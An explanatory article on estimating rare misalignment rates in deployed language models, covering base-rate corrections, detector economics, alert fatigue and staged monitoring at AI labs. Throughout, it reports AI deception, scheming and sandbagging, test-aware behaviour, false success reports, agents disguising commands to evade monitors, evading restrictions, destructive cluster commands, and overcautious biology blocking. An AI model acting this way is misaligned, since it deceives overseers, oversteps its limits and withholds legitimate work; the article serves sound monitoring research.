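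In GPT-5.1, calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Its rate fell sharply in GPT-5.2, then tripled in GPT-5.4. A low rate in one model is therefore weak evidence that the failure will stay rare, even when the forecast is for a lower rate. If OpenAI had stopped looking for calculator hacking because of the forecast, it would have missed the increase.

Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They ran this test retrospectively and consider it limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

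### Agents and public data

Agents are harder to simulate than chat. One run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. For about 120,000 runs in which its own staff used coding agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. It gave this model the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. A separate model then tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

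OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.5 to estimate how often its coding agents misbehave. The rate of grade 3 misbehavior, on a severity scale from 0 to 4, was 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and no run reached grade 4.

Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) did this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat estimates were much less accurate for failures that involve tools or long tasks, which are uncommon in that collection.

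### Why a flag rate is not a base rate

Each of these rates is the share of replies that a grader flagged. The same grader produced both the forecast and the production figures, so comparing them does not test the grader. Estimating a base rate from a flag rate requires correcting for the grader's misses and false alerts.

Write q for the flag rate. As in the formula for precision, it has two parts:

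q = pR + (1 − p)F

In the running example at a base rate of 0.1%, q is 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.09%. Anyone who took the flag rate for the base rate would overestimate the failure nearly elevenfold. Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. With q = 1.089%, R = 90% and F = 1%, it returns the true base rate of 0.1%.

When failures are rare, the correction works only if F is known very precisely. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is 1.1%, but the developer believes the false-positive rate is 1.0%. The detector then flags 0.09% + 1.099%, or 1.189% of sessions, and the corrected estimate is (1.189 − 1.0) / (90 − 1.0), or 0.21%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in F has more than doubled the estimate. If the true F were 0.9%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. At a base rate of 5%, mistaking 1.1% for 1.0% hardly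 matters, because the estimate would be 5.1%.

Measuring the false-positive rate, F, that precisely takes a lot of labelled data. A false-positive rate of 1%, measured on a random sample of 10,000 harmless sessions, has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the base rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the base rate would take about a million sessions.

This limits what can be concluded from the flag rates of OpenAI's deception monitor, 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI did not publish the monitor's false-positive rate, and calculating it from the published precision would require knowing what share of the test collection was deceptive. The table shows the corrected rates for three possible false-positive rates, assuming that the published recall of 84% holds for both models.

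| Assumed false-positive rate | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-5's true deception rate could be from 0.1% to 2.5%. The difference between the two models is much more certain, at 3.2 or 3.3 percentage points in every row. So if the monitor works equally well on both models, the flag rates are better evidence of the drop in deception than of GPT-5's remaining rate.

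That condition may not hold for later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a deception rate of 1.6% in production traffic. OpenAI reports 7.7% for GPT-5.1, so the rate seems to have risen after GPT-5 before it fell. Neither figure comes with the monitor's precision or recall. In April 2026, OpenAI added that GPT-5.2's chain of thought is somewhat less informative to a monitor than GPT-5's. In tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the monitor's recall dropped sharply. Some chains of thought stated that the model should not use a hint it had received, yet the model became more likely to answer wrongly. If something similar happens in ordinary chats, part of the fall to 1.6% comes from deception that the monitor missed.

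The result also depends on the categories and the sample. In Williams and colleagues' data, the nine categories outside disallowed content total at most 0.96% of GPT-5.2's replies, well below the card's 1.6%, and at most 1.13% of GPT-5.4's.

The false positive rate can also differ between models. On representative prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations causes false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models.

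### What it means to find no failures

Suppose someone checks 100,000 sessions and finds no failures. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^100,000, which is approximately e^(−100,000p). This chance falls to 5% when 100,000p is about 3, which means p is about 0.003%. The check therefore rules out only rates above about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. For n sessions without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, a rate of 0.003% would still mean 300 failures a day.

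OpenAI's launch card for GPT-5.4 reported that 100.0000% of GPT-5.2's outputs were free of extremist content. In the later study, graders flagged such content in GPT-5.2's replies at a rate of 0.8 per 100,000.

The rule assumes that the check catches every failure. If its recall is 90%, the limit rises to 3/(0.9n), or 0.0033% for 100,000 sessions. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,000 of those sessions even if none contained a failure, and someone would have to read them all before reporting a count of zero.

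Upper limits on failure rates must be looser when the kind of failure is unknown. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. If they had been looking for a single known failure with a perfect check, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004%. They claim only to have ruled out new kinds that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, because they assumed the audit would notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

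OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Even a large sample covers only the kinds of situation it was drawn from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

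### Falls in tests and falls in deployment

A failure can become much rarer in tests without becoming equally rare in use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured it indirectly by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting.

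Training reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, a factor of about 30, in more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training. On conversations meant to represent real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of about two. OpenAI notes that the two measurements use different methods and can't be compared directly. The 31.4% is probably not a base rate, since OpenAI's production monitor flagged only 4.8% of o3's responses.

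OpenAI did not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, and the training had made it more likely to recognise one. Scheming increased when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the chain of thought, and decreased when they inserted it.

Deployment simulation gives the model few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

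Rates in tests also depend on how the tester words the prompt. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 was deceptive in 3.4% of runs of a log-falsification test when the prompt stated its goal weakly and 21% when it stated the goal strongly. To turn these rates into a base rate, one would need to know how often real users write each kind of prompt.

In later models, the rates in tests and in production sometimes moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of GPT-5 responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, and the figures it later gave for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

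| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | not reported | 34.3% | 88.8% |

A developer who looked only at the browsing, coding and missing-image tests would have missed both the rise in the production rate and the fall that followed. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the production rate more than tripled while the browsing and coding results barely changed. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, it fell by almost four-fifths while the coding and missing-image results got worse. Some of the image prompts told the model to output only an integer, so it could not point out that the image was missing. In some of the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 tried to build the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably harmless.

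Tests can be more useful when developers base them on failures seen in use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

The same difficulty applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from production and from people trying to provoke failures. That comparison doesn't measure how often Astra fails in ordinary traffic. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought flags fewer of Astra's sessions, the model may be failing less often, or the monitor may be missing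 more of its failures.

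## When is a detector with mostly false alerts worth running?

A detector with mostly false alerts is worth running if the failures it catches matter more than the effort spent on all its alerts. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers in the running example read about 12 alerts for each real failure. Few companies would mind reading that many to catch an agent deleting a customer's database, but many would mind doing so to catch a badly formatted citation.

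### The break-even base rate

Write c for the cost of reviewing one alert and B for the value of a catch, meaning the harm avoided because a reviewer found the failure. Every review costs c, but it gains B only if the alert is correct. On average, a review pays when precision × B is greater than c, or

precision > c/B

If a catch is worth 100 reviews, precision has to be above 1%.

The lowest base rate at which reviews pay follows from the odds form of the precision formula. A precision of c/B means odds of c to B − c, and a flag multiplies the odds of a failure by R/F, recall divided by the false-positive rate. Reviews therefore break even when the odds before the flag are

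p / (1 − p) = (F/R) × c/(B − c)

In the running example, F/R is 1/90, and c/(B − c) is 1/99 if a catch is worth 100 reviews. The odds are then 1 to 8,910, or a base rate of about 0.011%.

The table gives illustrative numbers for 100,000 sessions, assuming one catch is worth 100 reviews. Reviews per catch is 1 divided by precision. The last column is the value of the catches, measured in reviews, minus the number of reviews.

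| Base rate | Catches | Alerts to review | Reviews per catch | Net value, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 1,890 | 2 | 88,110 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,089 | 12 | 7,911 |
| 0.02% | 18 | 1,018 | 57 | 782 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,009 | 112 | −109 |

A detector also has costs that don't depend on its alerts, such as computation, maintenance and any delay for users. If these come to k per session, the detector pays when

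pRB > c(pR + (1 − p)F) + k

If running the detector on 100,000 sessions costs as much as 500 reviews, the break-even base rate rises from 0.011% to 0.017%. An activation probe adds very little to the running cost, while a language model that reads every session can add a lot.

At a base rate of 0.02%, a detector can average 57 reviews per catch and still produce many alerts that aren't worth reading. The higher threshold from the earlier example, with 70% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate, would catch 14 of the 20 failures with 214 alerts. The lower threshold would catch four more but add 800 false alerts, so each extra catch would take about 200 reviews. If a catch is worth 100 reviews, the higher threshold is the better choice, and the detector remains worth running at that threshold down to a base rate of about 0.003%. A developer should therefore try raising the threshold before giving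 up on a detector.

### How the response changes the required precision

A review costs the same whether the alert is correct or false, but other responses mainly cost something when the alert is false. Write G for the net gain from acting on a real failure and L for the loss from acting on a harmless session. Acting pays when

precision > L/(L + G)

For a review, L is c and G is B − c, so the formula gives c/B again. The table applies the formula to four responses, using invented gains and losses measured in reviews. The last column shows the base rate at which the running example's detector would break even.

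| Response | Gain if correct | Loss if false | Required precision | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the session | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Human review | 99 | 1 | 1% | 0.011% |
| Block a user's request | 100 | 10 | 9% | 0.11% |
| Stop an agent | 100 | 100 | 50% | 1.1% |

Logging an alert has little benefit by itself because it prevents nothing, but it lets someone investigate later. Stopping an agent can destroy hours of legitimate work, so it is worth doing here only if at least half the alerts are correct.

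*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for false success, in which an agent reports success on a task it has failed. When the detector flagged the highest-scoring 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The paper similarly describes the detector as useful for choosing runs for human review but not precise enough to act on without review. False successes were common, at about 7% of runs, so the same detector would have much lower precision on a rare failure.

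Developers can also make false alerts less disruptive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user, so a false block rarely ends the run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

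### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a general method for this kind of decision. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) because measures of accuracy alone don't tell doctors whether a test improves decisions. The method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment or further tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which implies that the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

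For a detector, the threshold probability t is the required precision. Net benefit is

pR − (1 − p)F × t/(1 − t)

The second term converts false alerts into an equivalent number of lost catches, using the ratio that t implies. When t is 1% and the base rate is 0.1%, the running example's net benefit is 0.0008. Its 90 catches and 999 false alerts are worth as much as 80 catches with no false alerts. At a base rate of 0.01%, net benefit is slightly negative, so reviewing nothing would be better.

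Vickers and colleagues also describe a way to include the fixed cost. The developer decides the maximum number of sessions on which it would run a perfect detector to find one failure. If that maximum is 20,000, the developer subtracts 1/20,000 from net benefit, or five catches per 100,000 sessions.

This method's main advantage is that nobody needs to know B exactly. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with reviewing every session and reviewing none. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector in the running example beats both policies if a catch is worth anywhere between 12 and about 9,900 reviews. Two people who disagree about B by a factor of 100 could still agree to keep the detector.

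### Severe failures

The most common reason to accept false alerts is that the failure would be very harmful. If catching one failure is worth reviewing 10,000 alerts, the detector in the running example is worth running when the failure occurs in more than about one in 900,000 sessions.

Some catches plausibly justify many false alerts. Anthropic reports that during a long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose to publish this example, and it doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier blocked.

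Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but accepted them because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

This argument depends on B, which is usually a guess, and a large enough guess justifies any detector. B also measures only the harm that a catch prevents, which can be much less than the harm the failure does. If a reviewer reads the alert a day after an agent has leaked a password, the company can change the password but can't undo the leak. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this distinction for wrong answers from language models, and proposes ranking outputs for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm is at stake and how much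 the review costs. A severe failure that nobody can stop or repair may deserve less review time than a milder one that someone can fix.

### Faults shared by every copy of a model

All copies of a model have the same weights, so one confirmed failure can reveal a fault that affects every user. In that case, detecting the first failure is much more valuable than detecting the second.

Something similar happened with Fable 5's safeguards, which are also the same for every user. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them and reported it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The first catch can also be less valuable than it seems, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could do what the technique had made Fable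 5 do.

This argument justifies looking for a first case, but not reading every alert. At a base rate of 0.01%, the detector in the running example produces about 1,009 alerts per 100,000 sessions, and nine of them are real. Someone who read a random fifth of the alerts, about 200, would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one real failure. If all nine came from the same fault, seeing one might be enough. However, a detector that misses one example of a fault may miss them all, in which case running it on more sessions won't help.

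Finding a fault doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when its rate tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Detecting a known fault again is less useful than finding it the first time, but it can show that the fault has returned.

### Failures that the detector itself prevents

A failure may be rare because the detector is working. A filter can block the failure, and users who expect a block or a ban may stop trying to cause it. Judging the detector by the few failures that remain would then underestimate its value.

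Suppose the base rate is 0.01% with the detector running but would be 0.1% without it, and that catching or preventing a failure is worth 100 reviews. In 100,000 sessions, the detector requires 1,009 reviews. It catches nine failures and prevents 90 others, which together are worth 9,900 reviews, so it is worth running. Counting only the failures it catches would put its value at 900 reviews, less than the number it requires.

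Medical researchers know this problem from models that predict a patient's risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warning and prevent the drop, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model may get worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it, and that this may be a sign that the model is helping patients. Both papers treat using a prediction as an intervention whose effect can't be measured from the model's accuracy alone.

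The fact that a detector could deter a failure doesn't show that it does. If the failure is rare because developers trained it out of the model, the detector isn't what prevents it.

### Alert fatigue

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every real failure the detector flags. In practice, they miss more of these failures when most alerts are false.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this among radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital practice. With these added, about 1% of the practice's cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists also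 knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two conditions.

Laboratory experiments also support this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. For someone reviewing alerts, the share that are real failures is the detector's precision. In the running example, precision is close to 50% at a base rate of 1%, 10% at 0.1%, and 1% at 0.01%, so a reviewer would face almost the same conditions as the people in the experiment as the failure became rarer.

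The number of alerts matters too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 1.3 million reminders that a medical records system showed to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that the clinicians were overloaded rather than bored. The study was observational, and an earlier review that it cites found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

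Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks the user to approve its next command. Users approve 97% of these prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into one prompt per session, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

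If reviewers recognise only a share s of the failures that the detector flags, precision has to exceed c/(sB) instead of c/B. If a catch is worth 100 reviews and reviewers miss 30% of flagged failures, as in the mammography study, the running example's break-even base rate rises from 0.011% to 0.016%. If they recognised only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it would be 0.088%. Dedicated alert reviewers would probably do better, but the effect grows as failures become rarer, because precision and the reviewers' attention both fall.

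More review can let more failures through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones that trigger alerts. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but can't establish its size.

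### Refused users and lost review time

Blocking flagged sessions shifts the burden of false alerts from reviewers to users. If the running example's detector blocked every session it flagged, it would block 11 harmless sessions for each failure it caught at a base rate of 0.1%, and 111 at 0.01%. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, it would block about 100,000 harmless sessions a day.

These refusals fall mostly on people whose work produces hard negatives. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still blocks requests that could serve good or harmful ends. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the company's protective policies also interfered with independent tests of the model.

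A developer can reduce the harm from false alerts without removing the detector. Fable 5 passes blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Two months after launch, Anthropic also retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. If nearly all the original switches were false alerts and recall stayed the same, the lowest base rate at which the classifier is worth running would now be about a seventh of what it was. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful content but gives no recall figure.

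Review time is also limited. When a company runs several detectors, reading an alert from one means giving up whatever the reviewer could have found in the same time. Suppose one detector needs 112 reviews per catch and another needs 12. A catch from the first takes about nine times as much review time, so its alerts are worth reading only if the failure it targets is more than about nine times as harmful. An inexpensive automated check before human review would lower c for both.

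### When to retire a detector

A developer has a good case for retiring a detector if its net value is negative at every usable threshold and with every feasible response, even with generous estimates of B and the base rate. If reviewers have found no failures, a generous estimate of the base rate is the upper limit from the rule of three rather than zero. If a thorough check of 100,000 sessions finds no failures, that limit is low enough to justify retiring the running example's detector when a catch is worth 100 reviews. If a catch is worth 10,000 reviews, the developer would need about 2.7 million sessions without a failure.

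The developer also needs evidence that the detector can still detect the failure in the current model, because a broken detector would also catch nothing. The case for retiring the detector is stronger if another safeguard reliably stops the same failure, or if there is evidence that false alerts distract reviewers from other detectors. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after their hospital discontinued irrelevant ones.

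The developer can partially retire the detector by no longer reviewing its alerts but still logging its scores. Logging takes few resources and leaves a record to search if the failure returns.

The failure may be rare partly because of the detector. If the detector blocks requests, the developer can start by counting the real attempts it blocks. If there are many, the detector is part of the reason the failure is rare among completed sessions. To find out whether it also deters people from trying, the developer would need to turn it off for some users and see whether the failure becomes more common.

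In such a trial, the developer would randomly assign accounts to two groups. The detector would score sessions in both groups, but its flags would lead to blocks or penalties in only one. Reviewers would read the alerts without knowing which group each came from. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single sessions, because users need time to discover that the blocks have stopped. If the developer suspects that the model behaves better when it expects monitoring, the trial would also have to vary what the model can learn about the monitoring.

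To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the base rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, the trial would need about 260,000 sessions in each group, and reviewers would have to read about 2,600 alerts per group. The trial would need more sessions if a few users caused most of the failures. A short trial could also miss the detector's deterrent effect if that effect takes months to wear off, and users in one group might tell those in the other what they had found. For a failure such as help with a biological weapon, a developer couldn't responsibly withdraw the detector at all unless another safeguard covered the same requests.

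## How does staged review deal with false alerts?

Staged review, which engineers call a cascade, uses a second, more careful detector to check the first detector's flags so that people don't have to read them all. The first detector scores every session, so it has to use little compute, and the developer sets its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the failures. The second detector uses more compute per session but checks only the sessions that the first one flagged.

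At a base rate of 0.1%, the running example's detector flags 90 of the 100 failures in 100,000 sessions, along with 999 harmless sessions. Suppose a language model then reads those 1,089 sessions and keeps the flag on 90% of the real failures and 2% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers receive 81 correct alerts and 20 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to about 80%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%.

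In the odds form of the precision formula, each stage multiplies the odds of a failure by its own likelihood ratio. The first stage's ratio is 90 and the second's is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. The odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 4,050 to 999, or about 4 to 1. A single detector with 81% recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.02% to reach the same odds.

### What the second stage gains and loses

The table applies the same illustrative cascade to 100,000 sessions at three base rates. The last column is the number of reviews the second stage saves for each real failure it discards.

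| Base rate | Alerts, one stage | Alerts, two stages | Precision, two stages | Reviews saved per catch lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,890 | 830 | 98% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,089 | 101 | 80% | 110 |
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 28 | 29% | 1,090 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the second stage saves 988 reviews and discards nine real failures. If a catch is worth 100 reviews, those nine are worth 900 reviews, so the second stage is barely worthwhile even if running it takes no resources. If a catch is worth 1,000 reviews, the developer would do better to have people read every flag, if it has enough reviewers. At a base rate of 0.01%, the second stage is worthwhile even when a catch is worth 1,000 reviews, so a cascade becomes more useful as the failure becomes rarer.

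This comparison assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they are shown, which favours the one-stage list. If they missed 16% of the failures in that list and 7% in the two-stage list, in line with the image-search experiment described earlier, they would recognise about 76 of the 90 failures in the one-stage list and about 75 of the 81 in the two-stage list. The cascade would then catch almost as many failures and take less than a tenth as much of the reviewers' time.

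Later stages can't recover a failure that the first detector missed, so it makes sense to lower the first threshold. At the lower threshold from the earlier example, with 95% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, the first stage would flag 95 failures and 2,997 harmless sessions. The same second stage would leave about 86 correct alerts and 60 false ones. Overall recall would rise from 81% to about 86%, but precision would fall to 59% and the second stage would have to process nearly three times as many sessions.

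### When the stages share mistakes

The 2% in the example is a share of the harmless sessions that the first detector has already flagged. Many of these are hard negatives, such as a session where a security engineer asks for help testing their company's login page. A second detector that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless sessions may wrongly flag a much larger share of these, especially if it was trained on the same examples as the first detector.

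If 30% of the false flags pass the second stage, reviewers receive 300 false alerts alongside the 81 correct ones, and precision is about 21%. The second stage's likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 45. Developers need to measure the second detector on sessions that the first one flagged, because its results on ordinary traffic can make the cascade look much better than it is.

The cascade loses fewer real failures when the detectors agree on them. If the second detector recognises every failure that the first one does, the cascade keeps the first detector's 90% recall. If each detector catches 90% of all failures but they never miss the same one, the cascade catches only 80%. Two very similar detectors will therefore discard few real failures but also few false alerts.

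A later stage can correct more of the first stage's false alerts if it has evidence the first stage lacked. Cunningham and colleagues found that activation probes and text classifiers pick up partly different signs of harmful content. Combining their scores made Anthropic's weapons filter harder to get around than using either type alone did.

### Cascades for misuse at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

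Cascades also save computation. If the first detector costs a per session, the second costs e, and the first flags a share q of sessions, the average cost per session is

a + qe

When failures are rare, q nearly equals the first detector's false-positive rate. A first stage that raises fewer false alerts therefore leaves the second stage with less to review.

Anthropic's first cascade used two language-model classifiers to score exchanges (a user's prompt and the model's reply). The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. By the formula, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of that average.

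Cunningham and colleagues report that this cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced. Updating the second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about a factor of two for the staging and other changes.

The cascade seemed about as hard to get around as the single classifier. Paid testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the cascade and two in 226,000 attempts on the earlier system, which are nearly the same rate. But these counts are small, and the testers took less time on average to find a weakness in the cascade.

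The first stage used most of the compute, so Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The new second stage combined a probe with a text classifier. This version used an eighth as much compute as the first cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment, where it scored production traffic without blocking anything. This trial produced the 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier. An earlier version of the filter had refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computing costs by 23%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the newer system would reduce flags from 38,000 to 5,000. Most of the 5,000 could still be false. If 0.01% of exchanges involved weapons requests and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of its flags would be correct.

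Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyber-attack requests uses a probe with two thresholds. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade reads users' prompts but not the model's replies.

Kramár and colleagues report that consulting the language model on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. They also report that a cascade did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. The error in these comparisons combines false positives and misses, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary traffic.

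The two companies' cascades treat high scores differently. Anthropic's second stage checks everything the first stage flags, while Google DeepMind's cascade skips the language model for prompts on which the probe is most confident. This saves computation, but the language model can't correct a confident false alert. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 prompts include about 100 attacks. If 0.1% of the harmless prompts scored above the upper threshold, they would produce about 100 false alerts. For a rare failure, the upper threshold has to be high enough that almost no harmless prompt reaches it.

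Anthropic has since added another low-compute detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. Following a short instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few words of output.

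At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which also makes mistakes, so self-assessment could catch a higher or lower share of all misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But it may repeat mistakes from the model's original reply, because a disguised request that fooled Claude once could fool it again.

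### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses staged review to look for misconduct by the agents its staff use. In March 2026, the review of internal coding agents had a single automated stage. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought and tool calls. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

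The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and trying to manipulate users with planted instructions. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The company sorted behaviours into frequency categories, such as "rare" and "never", but a behaviour that the monitor missed would also be listed as "never".

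One objection was that a model might share the faults of the copies it monitors, or even cover for them. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the risk and said they ran several monitors on each session, including some based on older models. They still thought the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring, partly because most of the misconduct they saw came from agents too eager to finish a task.

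OpenAI later expanded the system, which it described on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It now has four automated stages followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes score the agent's activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as many failures as possible, even at the cost of false alerts.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
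3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert someone.
5. A person examines the alert and the affected systems. High-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes where OpenAI has paging switched on, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically.

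The later stages use evidence that the probes don't have. An authorised hacking exercise and a real break-in can look almost the same in an agent's recent messages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, the investigating agent can check what an evaluation was for. Network logs can then show whether the monitored agent reached a system outside the evaluation.

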